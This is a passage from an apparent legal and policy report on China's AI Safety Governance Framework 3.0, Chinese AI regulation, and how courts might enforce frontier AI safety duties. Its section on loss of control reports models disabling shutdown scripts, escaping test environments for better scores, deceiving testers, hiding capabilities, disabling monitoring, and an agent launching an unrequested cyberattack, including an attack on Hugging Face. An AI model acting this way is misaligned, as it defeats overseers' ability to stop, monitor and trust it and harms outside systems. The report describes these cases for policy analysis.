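The main document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework lists the risks of AI in general, matches them with countermeasures, and advises everyone from model developers to ordinary users, which makes it quite different from a single company's safety framework.

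The framework is advisory. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a law professor, called it "not mandatory" on state television but said regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies. That is a realistic prospect, because an earlier TC260 document became mandatory in practice. In 2023 seven agencies issued binding measures on generative AI, which require a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. TC260 then published technical requirements for the assessment. These were formally guidance, but a company that ignored them had little chance of registering. Among other things, companies had to write at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer, and show that it refused at least 95% of them.

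China requires a check before release, which no American state does, but the check was designed mainly to screen content. The first of the five risk categories in the 2024 requirements is material that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the same term covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen and a model that criticises the Party.

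The legislature has done less. In October 2025 it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research, data and computing infrastructure, to improve ethical rules, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no specific duties for developers and no penalties, though regulators can cite it when they write rules that contain them.

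In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise, as Zhipu had at Seoul, to publish a safety framework or to hold back a model they could not make safe. A new version in July 2025 added international cooperation and precautions against frontier risks. The state-run institute behind it planned to follow up with disclosure and testing, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025).

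The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework came the same month from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets a yellow line, at which a developer adds safeguards, and a red line, at which it stops development or deployment. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The framework comes very close to what the companies promised at Seoul, but no Chinese law requires a developer to adopt it.

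| Document | Issued by | Legal effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Seven government agencies | Binding on services offered to the public; officials can order a service to stop |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI article (in force 2026) | National legislature | No specific duty; directs the state to strengthen supervision |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | TC260 | Advice that regulators may use as a benchmark |
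| Industry commitments (2024, revised 2025) | Industry bodies and companies | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary |

CSIS found four duties in every text it compared. Chinese documents amply cover the duties to assess and mitigate risk, but the duty to write and publish a framework appears only in voluntary texts.

### Loss of control in versions 2.0 and 3.0

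The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, mentioned as a remote possibility that AI might become self-aware and escape human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It warned that future systems might "pose risks of competing with humanity for control" (quoted in Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

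Version 3.0 of TC260's framework treats unexpected behaviour as a present danger, and now lists it with hallucination among the ordinary defects of AI models. Such behaviour includes taking permissions or resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, and hiding capabilities. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It doesn't name the companies, but the second example closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face two months earlier. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may go beyond what people can predict or control.

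The framework's proposed measures are less specific than its description of the risks. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It also has a separate risk category and appendix for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. However, it commits only to studying shared principles for catastrophic risks, and it calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority". It grades risks by factors such as where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It doesn't list training compute as a factor, so a developer can't use the number of operations in a training run to determine whether the strictest advice applies.

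### Weapons and open-weight models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. Version 2.0 described the danger as losing control, including through models that look up information as they answer, of knowledge that extremists and terrorists could use.

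The clearest change in version 3.0 is a separate section on cyberattacks. It describes attackers who need only give instructions in everyday language, and who could build cyber weapons that act and spread by themselves. It also describes an agent that starts an attack nobody asked for because the attack helps it complete a legitimate task. A rule against malicious users would not help in that case, because the user has no malicious intent.

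Chinese experts had been discussing these dangers with foreigners for months. In April 2026 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio and others in London. They signed a statement that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report by 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026), followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It examines how terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse AI, and whether China and the United States could stop them together. The documents show one way the ideas could have spread, but neither proves that the foreign contacts changed the framework.

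Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest subject for the drafters because China's leading developers are best known for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Version 2.0 responded to the worldwide spread of these models. That version warned that a flaw in an open model passes into every product built on it, and that criminals could retrain one for their own ends. Version 3.0 says more directly that these problems are hard to fix because users can remove or bypass the safeguards, and the developer can't send a repair to copies it doesn't control.

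But TC260 also criticises closed models, the kind that most leading American companies sell, because their makers design the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to audit them. Both criticisms are fair, but making them together lets the drafters avoid concluding that the most dangerous weights should stay private. Version 3.0 instead sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of the interview with Wen. That puts much of the burden on users, whom an advisory text can hardly restrain. Chinese developers also have a real argument for openness, because security teams can inspect and adapt such models for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. The argument weakens as the models get better at attacking, because attackers can use a model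 on the day of its release, before defenders have had time to repair their systems.

### Who drafts the rules and who can object

State institutes, universities and companies take part in the committee's work. TC260 organised bodies including the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator to work on version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that leading companies also helped with version 2.0. The official accounts of the drafting mention no public consultation.

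More technical documents do go out for public comment. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, lists 22 organisations among its drafters. Six are technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant, and two are state-owned banks. Most of the others are state research institutes or centres attached to ministries. The list includes no consumer association, trade union or campaign group. Anyone may comment on the draft, but the companies had the chance to shape it before it was released.

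Comments on a draft can change the final rules, as they did with China's 2023 measures on generative AI. The draft was much stricter. It would have required training data to be true and accurate, and given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. After companies and legal scholars objected, officials removed the deadline, softened the accuracy requirement, and exempted research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public. The exemption leaves a gap for models used internally, which some lawyers also see in the EU's AI Act.

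The consultation did not change the ban on content that threatens the state. Officials listened to arguments about how developers should meet their duties, but people could not safely argue that the Party should not decide what a model may output. In the terms used for disputes over norms, China allows much applicatory contestation, which concerns how rules are applied, but does not allow challenges to the validity of the rules that matter most to its leaders. Experts inside the state system may also criticise its performance. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, said in public that regular testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards was still missing (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

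The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law received even less public scrutiny than the measures. The legislature published a draft amendment for comment in September 2025, but the article first appeared in the next version, in late October, and the legislature passed the amendment within days. Britain's ministers also added their AI clause to a cyber bill at a late stage, but there a critic could attack the government for it in print, and opposition members could vote against the clause.

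Enforcement will depend on the same institutions. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in a state television report, republished by 央广网, that the new approach combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. On paper, this is stronger than California's law, which requires no outside check. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and spot checks can reach only some of them.

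### A developer's duty of care in court

No Chinese court is known to have ruled on a developer's duty to prevent a catastrophe or a loss of control. The nearest decision concerns a chatbot that gave a man false information about a university. After he corrected it, its replies still described the information as correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which rejected his claim in a ruling that Chinese media reported in January 2026.

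The judges held that a chatbot can't make promises on its company's behalf, and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault. Under the duty of care they set out, a developer must strictly prevent content that the law forbids. For ordinary errors, it must warn users clearly and take the industry's usual measures against inaccuracy. The company had done so, and the judges also considered that it had registered its model and passed a security assessment.

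The reference to common industry measures could matter a great deal for frontier safety. If companies widely adopted the testing in the voluntary commitments, a judge might treat it as part of reasonable care, which would give the commitments some legal force. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court adopted the same fault-based approach in an opinion that guides lower courts. Under its official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. Having a body seems a poor guide to severe risk, because an AI agent could attack a power grid without one.

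### Adoption without free public debate

The three versions of the framework are iterations, in that each restates the previous one in new circumstances and changes its meaning. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they have an original that everyone involved treats as authoritative. This is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 and which the drafters say they are carrying out. But the initiative's authority comes from Xi, as the leader who announced it.

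On Benhabib's account, the process does not qualify as democratic iteration. Her test is whether the people bound by a rule could assent to it while free to refuse. Chinese citizens can't form a party to oppose the framework or elect legislators to replace it. Many of them may well approve of it, but observers can learn little from their approval where open opposition is dangerous.

Local actors clearly fitted the foreign idea to what was already there, which is the narrower test in localisation theory. TC260 placed loss of control within an existing system of standards, registration and content control, and under an official slogan about balancing development and security. The drafters added export controls imposed by "individual countries" to the supply chain risks, an obvious reference to American limits on chips. They also want the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed,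 to play a leading part in global governance. China therefore has a motive like the one Acharya found in Southeast Asia, because the foreign idea raises China's standing. Scientists such as Yao, who has great prestige at home, fit Acharya's description of credible local advocates.

Neither theory establishes whether the result makes anyone safer. A defender of the Chinese approach can say that a safeguard against biological weapons protects a family in Lagos equally well whoever wrote it. That family can't vote in California or the European Union either, so outsiders also wrote the American and European rules that affect it. The quick revisions suggest that experts may also act sooner than a legislature would.

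The argument for trusting experts to write China's safety frameworks is good for risks on which the Chinese state and the rest of humanity have the same interests, including most catastrophic accidents. It fails where the state is itself the danger. A government that uses AI to track dissidents will not list that as a risk in its own framework, and no one in China can force it to. Experts can also underrate a risk, and the correction then has to come from colleagues who notice the mistake and are willing to tell their superiors.

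Another reply is that democracies draft these rules in much the same way. Companies and specialists did most of the work on the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code, and CSIS found that the American bills that passed were the ones closest to company practice. Singhal goes further and argues that Western laws let the developers being regulated decide which risks are tolerable. In his view, requiring companies to publish and follow their own frameworks only entrenches this. A defender of China's approach could add that a national standards committee at least answers to someone other than the companies.

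China's framework and its Western counterparts were drafted in largely similar ways, and the Western texts are not democratic just because they were written in democracies. The main difference is in what happens afterwards. American supporters of compulsory audits could try again in Illinois after losing elsewhere, and outsiders could expose and criticise OpenAI's security incidents. Their Chinese counterparts have much less room to do either. Under rules from 2021, someone who finds a software flaw may not publish the details before the maker has fixed it, unless officials agree. There are sensible security reasons for this rule, but combined with press censorship it means that outsiders may never learn whether Chinese developers follow the framework.

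## What courts do with safety norms

In most democracies, outsiders who learn that a developer has ignored a danger can sue, or press a public official to sue, and a judge may then have to decide how much care the developer owed. Even a non-binding norm can influence that decision. Judges can also strike down a statute that adopts a norm. No court is yet known to have decided a case by applying a frontier safety duty, so the best guides to what judges might do are older cases about tugboats, harassment and climate change.

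### Workplace rules from a women's rights treaty

India had no statute against sexual harassment at work when activists and NGOs took the problem to its Supreme Court, after the alleged gang rape of a social worker in a Rajasthan village. The court wrote the missing rules itself. Chief Justice Verma (1997), in *Vishaka & Ors vs State Of Rajasthan & Ors*, reached them in four steps:

1. Harassment violates rights in India's constitution, including equality, life and liberty, and the freedom to practise an occupation, which depends on a safe workplace.
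2. People can petition the Supreme Court directly to enforce these rights. Because harassment keeps happening, an effective order has to prevent it as well as punish it.
3. Where no statute covers a subject, judges should interpret constitutional rights in the light of international conventions that are consistent with them. India had ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1993.
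4. The convention promises women equality and safe conditions at work but does not define harassment. The committee that monitors the convention had defined it in a recommendation, and the court copied that definition almost word for word.

The resulting guidelines required employers to prevent harassment and set up a complaints committee headed by a woman, with a member from an outside body. They bound every workplace until Parliament passed a law in 2013.

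The case shows that soft law, here the committee's recommendation, can become binding without a vote. But the judges could use the recommendation only because it explained a treaty that India had ratified, and the treaty helped them interpret rights that Indians already had. The government, through its solicitor general, also agreed to the guidelines. Even so, the Supreme Court found in 2012 that many states had still not implemented the guidelines properly.

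### A climate target that became a legal duty

In 2013, the environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch government to make it cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government did not agree to this, but a district court ordered the cut on the basis of the duty of care in Dutch negligence law. An appeal court and then the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order on human rights grounds.

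The judges started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts apply directly. Its rights to life and to private and family life require a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk it knows about. "Immediate" means the risk directly threatens people, even if the harm is decades away. The duty also covers dangers to a whole population, so Urgenda could sue on behalf of Dutch residents under a national rule that lets foundations pool similar interests.

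The Dutch government replied that climate change was a global problem and that Dutch emissions made little difference to it. The judges rejected this argument because every country could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. They held that each state had to do its part.

The Dutch judges still had to decide how large that part was. They said this was normally a question for politicians, and that the international climate targets were not binding. But the European Court of Human Rights interprets the convention partly by looking for "common ground" among states, and it can find this in agreements that the state in question never ratified. The judges found such common ground in a scenario that the UN's climate science panel published in 2007, in which developed countries cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020. Governments had endorsed that range at successive climate conferences. The Netherlands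 had aimed for 30% until 2011, then lowered its target without explaining why the lower figure was safe.

The judges stressed that courts should turn non-binding agreements into duties only in "clear-cut cases". They ordered 25%, the bottom of the range, and let the government choose how to achieve it. A commentator for the blog Strasbourg Observers (2020) had earlier doubted that anyone could derive such an exact figure from rights this general, but found the scientific and political consensus persuasive.

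Dutch emissions in 2020 were about a quarter below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* lists the order as implemented. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the convention by doing too little about climate change.

### A similar case about frontier AI

| | Vishaka | Urgenda | Frontier AI safety norms |
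|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Equality, life and liberty, freedom of occupation | Life; private and family life | Life, where the state has a duty to protect it |
| Treaty | UN convention on discrimination against women | European human rights and UN climate conventions | None with duties specific to frontier models |
| Agreed content | A committee's definition of harassment | A cut of 25–40% by 2020 | Broad duties, with no agreed level of acceptable risk |
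| Claimant | Activists and NGOs | A foundation representing residents | Depends on national rules about who may sue |
| Government's position | Agreed to the guidelines | Accepted the danger, disputed the target | Often accepts the danger, disputes the legal duty |

Such a case could succeed in Europe despite the lack of an AI treaty, because the right to life could provide the legal basis, as it did in Urgenda. A claimant could argue that a government knew about the danger if it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

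The claimant would have more trouble proving what the government should have done. The shared texts set no level of tolerable risk, and experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. A court that followed Urgenda closely might therefore rule only that a government must do something. Governments could easily meet that test. Britain, for example, could point to its testing institute.

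The Dutch judges' reasoning is more useful against the claim by Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, that no one country could pass a general AI law. The Dutch government made a similar argument about emissions and lost. But the judges also relied on the fact that every tonne of avoided emissions helps a little, whereas a British AI rule might not reduce the risk at all if the dangerous model were in California and its developer ignored the rule.

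This route is mostly closed in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. An American who wants a court to apply a safety norm usually has to sue the company.

### Industry custom as evidence of care

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the claimant's loss. Statutes rarely define reasonable care for a new technology, so lawyers often look at what others in the industry do.

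A storm in March 1928 led to the classic American case on how much weight courts should give that evidence. Two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but the tugs had no working radio receivers. Four other tows had already taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and neither had most of its competitors.

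In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand (1932) held the tugs liable for not having radios, which were cheap, fairly reliable, and the only way to learn of distant storms. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what care requires. He didn't strictly need to go so far, because the industry had no settled custom. Some owners had radios, which he thought was enough to show that the others were too slack. The barges' owner had to share the cost because the barges had leaked and their pumps had failed.

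Fifteen years later, in a case about an unattended barge, Hand turned the idea into a formula. A precaution is required if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*). Suppose a $10 million test would lower the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so a developer that skips it is careless. If the test lowered the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it would prevent an expected loss of $2 million, and skipping it would be reasonable.

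Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so judges would probably rely on custom more than the formula suggests. Safety frameworks could matter as evidence of that custom. If most leading developers test their models for help with biological weapons before release, a developer that doesn't will struggle to show that its conduct was reasonable. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had courts compare companies' precautions in this way, but lawyers can offer the same comparison without a statute. Under Hand's reasoning, a developer that leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard can't excuse itself by showing that every other developer left it out too.

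A company's own framework can also be used as evidence against it. American courts generally let juries hear that a defendant broke its internal rules, though those rules don't set the legal standard. One reason is that a company could otherwise protect itself by promising less, which is a real danger when developers write their own frameworks.

Claimants have an easier task when the defendant has broken a statute. California law presumes that a defendant was careless if its violation of a statute caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to the kind of person it was designed to protect. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can enforce it directly, but someone hurt in an AI catastrophe might use this presumption to rely on it. No claimant is known to have tried this.

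### Claims against chatbot developers

The best-known suits against AI companies concern suicides rather than large-scale catastrophes. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product and marketed it to children. She also sued Google over its role in developing the chatbot.

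In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including negligence. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether anyone had been careless. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

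In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. They also say that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to release the model sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the teenager got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use. No court is known to have ruled on whether the company was at fault.

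The allegation about testing makes *Raine* relevant to frontier models because, if the case reaches trial, a jury might have to decide how much testing a careful developer does before release. But the case concerns a danger that companies' frontier frameworks mostly leave out, and a ruling on how a chatbot should talk to a teenager would have little bearing on biological weapons.

A claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the misuse that those frameworks cover, because the gunman used a chatbot before killing other people. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer could make the same argument about a terrorist, but the argument would be less convincing if the company's own framework had predicted that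 kind of misuse and described how to detect it.

### Public officials and campaigners in court

State officials have begun to sue too. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. The suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents.

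On 16 November, California filed the suit most directly about frontier safety, over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to the California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's main arguments are that the company's conduct is a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

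Bonta has good reasons to rely on general law here, because SB 53's penalties are small and its reporting duty leaves out most near misses. Under public nuisance law, a judge can order a defendant to stop unreasonably interfering with the rights of the public at large. But the doctrine is unpredictable. California courts applied it to makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer.

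OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about how the state chooses its targets, but it is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness because, as Hand told the tug owner, a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. OpenAI's better argument is that no adequate safeguard was available. To support it, the company would need evidence of what it could have done and at what cost.

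Four days earlier, campaign groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They wanted to freeze AI models, according to the headline of Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private claimants under that statute must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the groups could plausibly meet it too.

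Much of the claimants' evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive on a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a securities filing in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could disable monitoring. Using such statements is fair and gives published safety information some legal force. But it also gives companies a reason to publish less, which would damage the norm of openness that the claimants want courts to protect. A legal duty to disclose reduces this problem because it makes staying silent legally risky too.

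### Disclosure duties and free speech

A duty to publish can be unconstitutional in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels opinions, which means the state has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. Judges generally apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules on commercial speech.

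Under the most lenient test for compelled speech, which comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The parties therefore often dispute which kind of speech the law compels.

A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The social media company X sued. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *X Corp v Bonta* that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment, because they would make a company reveal its opinions on contested political questions. California later agreed not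 to enforce them.

A month before the X decision, the same court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess the risk of children seeing harmful material and plan to reduce it. The judges thought the requirement made companies act as censors for the state. SB 53 looks similar on the surface because it makes developers assess a danger and write down what they will do about it.

Yet the differences favour SB 53. It defines catastrophic risks mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, and a developer does not have to say which political views it considers hateful. Its incident reports go to officials and mostly concern events, and its transparency reports cover matters such as whether outsiders took part in testing. The requirement that a company explain how it judges catastrophic risk is easier to challenge. A challenger could say that it compels an opinion on a disputed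 subject, and quote President Trump's "hoax" remark. A challenger could also argue that making a model refuse dangerous questions restricts speech, though the judge in Garcia's case was unwilling to assume that a chatbot's output is speech.

In a November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The ruling is consistent with a distinction between what a company can measure and what it has to estimate or predict. If later rulings follow that distinction, SB 53's factual reports should be safer from legal challenge than its risk assessments.

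The first direct test for AI concerns a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The AI company xAI argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. A federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. On appeal, California defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, which is the language of intermediate scrutiny (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later.

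If California wins against xAI, the ruling would support SB 53, since lists of data sources and safety tests are both mostly factual. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would matter less, because SB 53 lets companies redact them. No developer is known to have challenged SB 53. Doing so would embarrass a company that promised transparency at Seoul.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden that trade even if Congress has passed no law. Opponents of state AI laws argue California is in effect regulating the whole country. The December 2025 executive order included this argument among the grounds for the federal litigation task force to use.

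In 2023 the US Supreme Court made it much harder to challenge a state law over its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the affected farms were in other states, and the producers said they would have to change their methods nationwide. The court rejected their challenge, holding that a law is not invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state, provided it doesn't favour local businesses over outsiders.

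SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so it does not discriminate against out-of-state developers. The remaining test is an older one, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A large developer would struggle to show that publishing a framework is such a burden, particularly if it already publishes one.

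A ban on releasing unsafe models, like the one in SB 1047, would be a closer case. The developer could in theory sell everywhere except California, as pork producers could, but it might have to withhold the model from the whole country because people can reach an online service from anywhere. Even so, the pork decision gives the state a good defence.

### How the EU's Code could reach Luxembourg

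The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on how to interpret the AI Act. It is not known to have received any questions about the Code of Practice or the duties for models with systemic risk, though one could reach it in several ways.

The most likely case is an appeal by a developer against a fine. The developer would have two months to bring the case before the EU's General Court, and could then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the European Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, for example, the company could argue, as some lawyers do, that the Act does not cover a model still in testing. The court would then have to settle that question, and it might use the Code as a guide to what the Act requires.

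A company that dislikes the Code could not easily challenge it directly, because EU courts annul only acts with binding legal effects. An indirect challenge could go through a national court, whose judges can ask the Court of Justice about EU law when they need the answer to decide a case. In 2021 the Court of Justice reviewed non-binding banking guidelines after such a request, although it held that nobody could have sued to annul them. Industry could use this route to argue that compulsory outside evaluation goes beyond the Act.

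The court has also interpreted rules that private experts wrote. In 2016 it answered questions from Ireland about a technical standard for crushed rock, after a builder blamed the material for cracks in a youth centre. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it to implement an EU law. The Code has a similar origin, so the court could plausibly claim the power to interpret it.

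Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the harm that occurred. Someone injured by an AI system could argue that the developer's duties under the AI Act are requirements of this kind. A national court might well ask the EU Court of Justice to decide whether they are.

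### Why no court has applied a frontier safety duty

The statutes are very new, and officials have had little time to enforce even those that have taken effect. Courts are slow even when they apply established law. Urgenda waited six years for its final judgment, and Judge Hand's decision in The T.J. Hooper came four years after the storm.

Few people can start a case. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and they may prefer to use general laws with stronger remedies. Only the Commission can fine a developer for breaching the EU's frontier duties. Officials can also get a company to change without a judgment, by asking questions or negotiating commitments. In American federal courts, a private claimant needs a concrete injury of their own, and a small chance of catastrophe that everyone shares rarely counts. The Dutch judges, however, accepted that residents could combine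 their interests in avoiding that kind of danger.

People who have suffered an injury can get their cases into court, but many of them settle, and the public then gets no ruling on what careful developers do. Garcia had good reasons to accept an agreement rather than risk years of appeals, and companies have an interest in avoiding a precedent.

Causation would be the hardest part of a catastrophe case. Hand could infer that a radio would have saved the barges because the masters admitted they would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a weapon, the victims would have to show that the model gave help he couldn't have found elsewhere, and that the omitted test or safeguard would have stopped him. The developer would hold most of the evidence. Causation is easier to prove in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because investigators can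 use logs to trace the attack to particular models, and the damage doesn't depend on a human criminal's actions.

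## Conditions for success and points where the process stalls

No court has yet enforced a frontier safety duty, so norms have entered national law almost entirely through legislators and officials. They started with roughly the same few texts but adopted very different parts of them.

| Case | What it took from the shared norms | What it changed | Who could object | What triggered movement | Does it bind anyone now? |
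|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk assessment and mitigation; safety frameworks, through the Code | Added deadlines and outside evaluation; weakened publication | Companies, academics and campaign groups | The spread of generative AI after ChatGPT | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | The duty to write, publish and follow a framework | Left out the promise to hold back unsafe models; added incident reports | Companies, campaigners, the governor | The 2024 veto and the expert report | Yes, since January 2026 |
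| New York | Same as California | Added a supervising office | Same as California | California's law, which became the model | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as California | Added an annual audit | Same as California | The two earlier state laws | In stages from January 2027 |
| US federal government | Testing before release | Kept it voluntary | Companies, states, members of Congress | Anthropic's Mythos model | No |
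| Britain | Testing before release, by a state institute | Kept it voluntary | MPs, but with no frontier bill to amend | The Bletchley summit | No |
| South Korea | Risk assessment, mitigation, preparation for incidents | Left out publication and limits on release | Legislators, some civil society groups | A plan for national AI growth | In force, but it covered no model at first |
| China | Risk assessment and mitigation, as advice | Joined them to content control | Experts and companies, within limits | State plans and reports of incidents | The framework doesn't; the registration rules do |
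| Courts | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Anyone with standing to sue | Deaths, and the attack on Hugging Face | No ruling yet |

### Why the laws resemble each other

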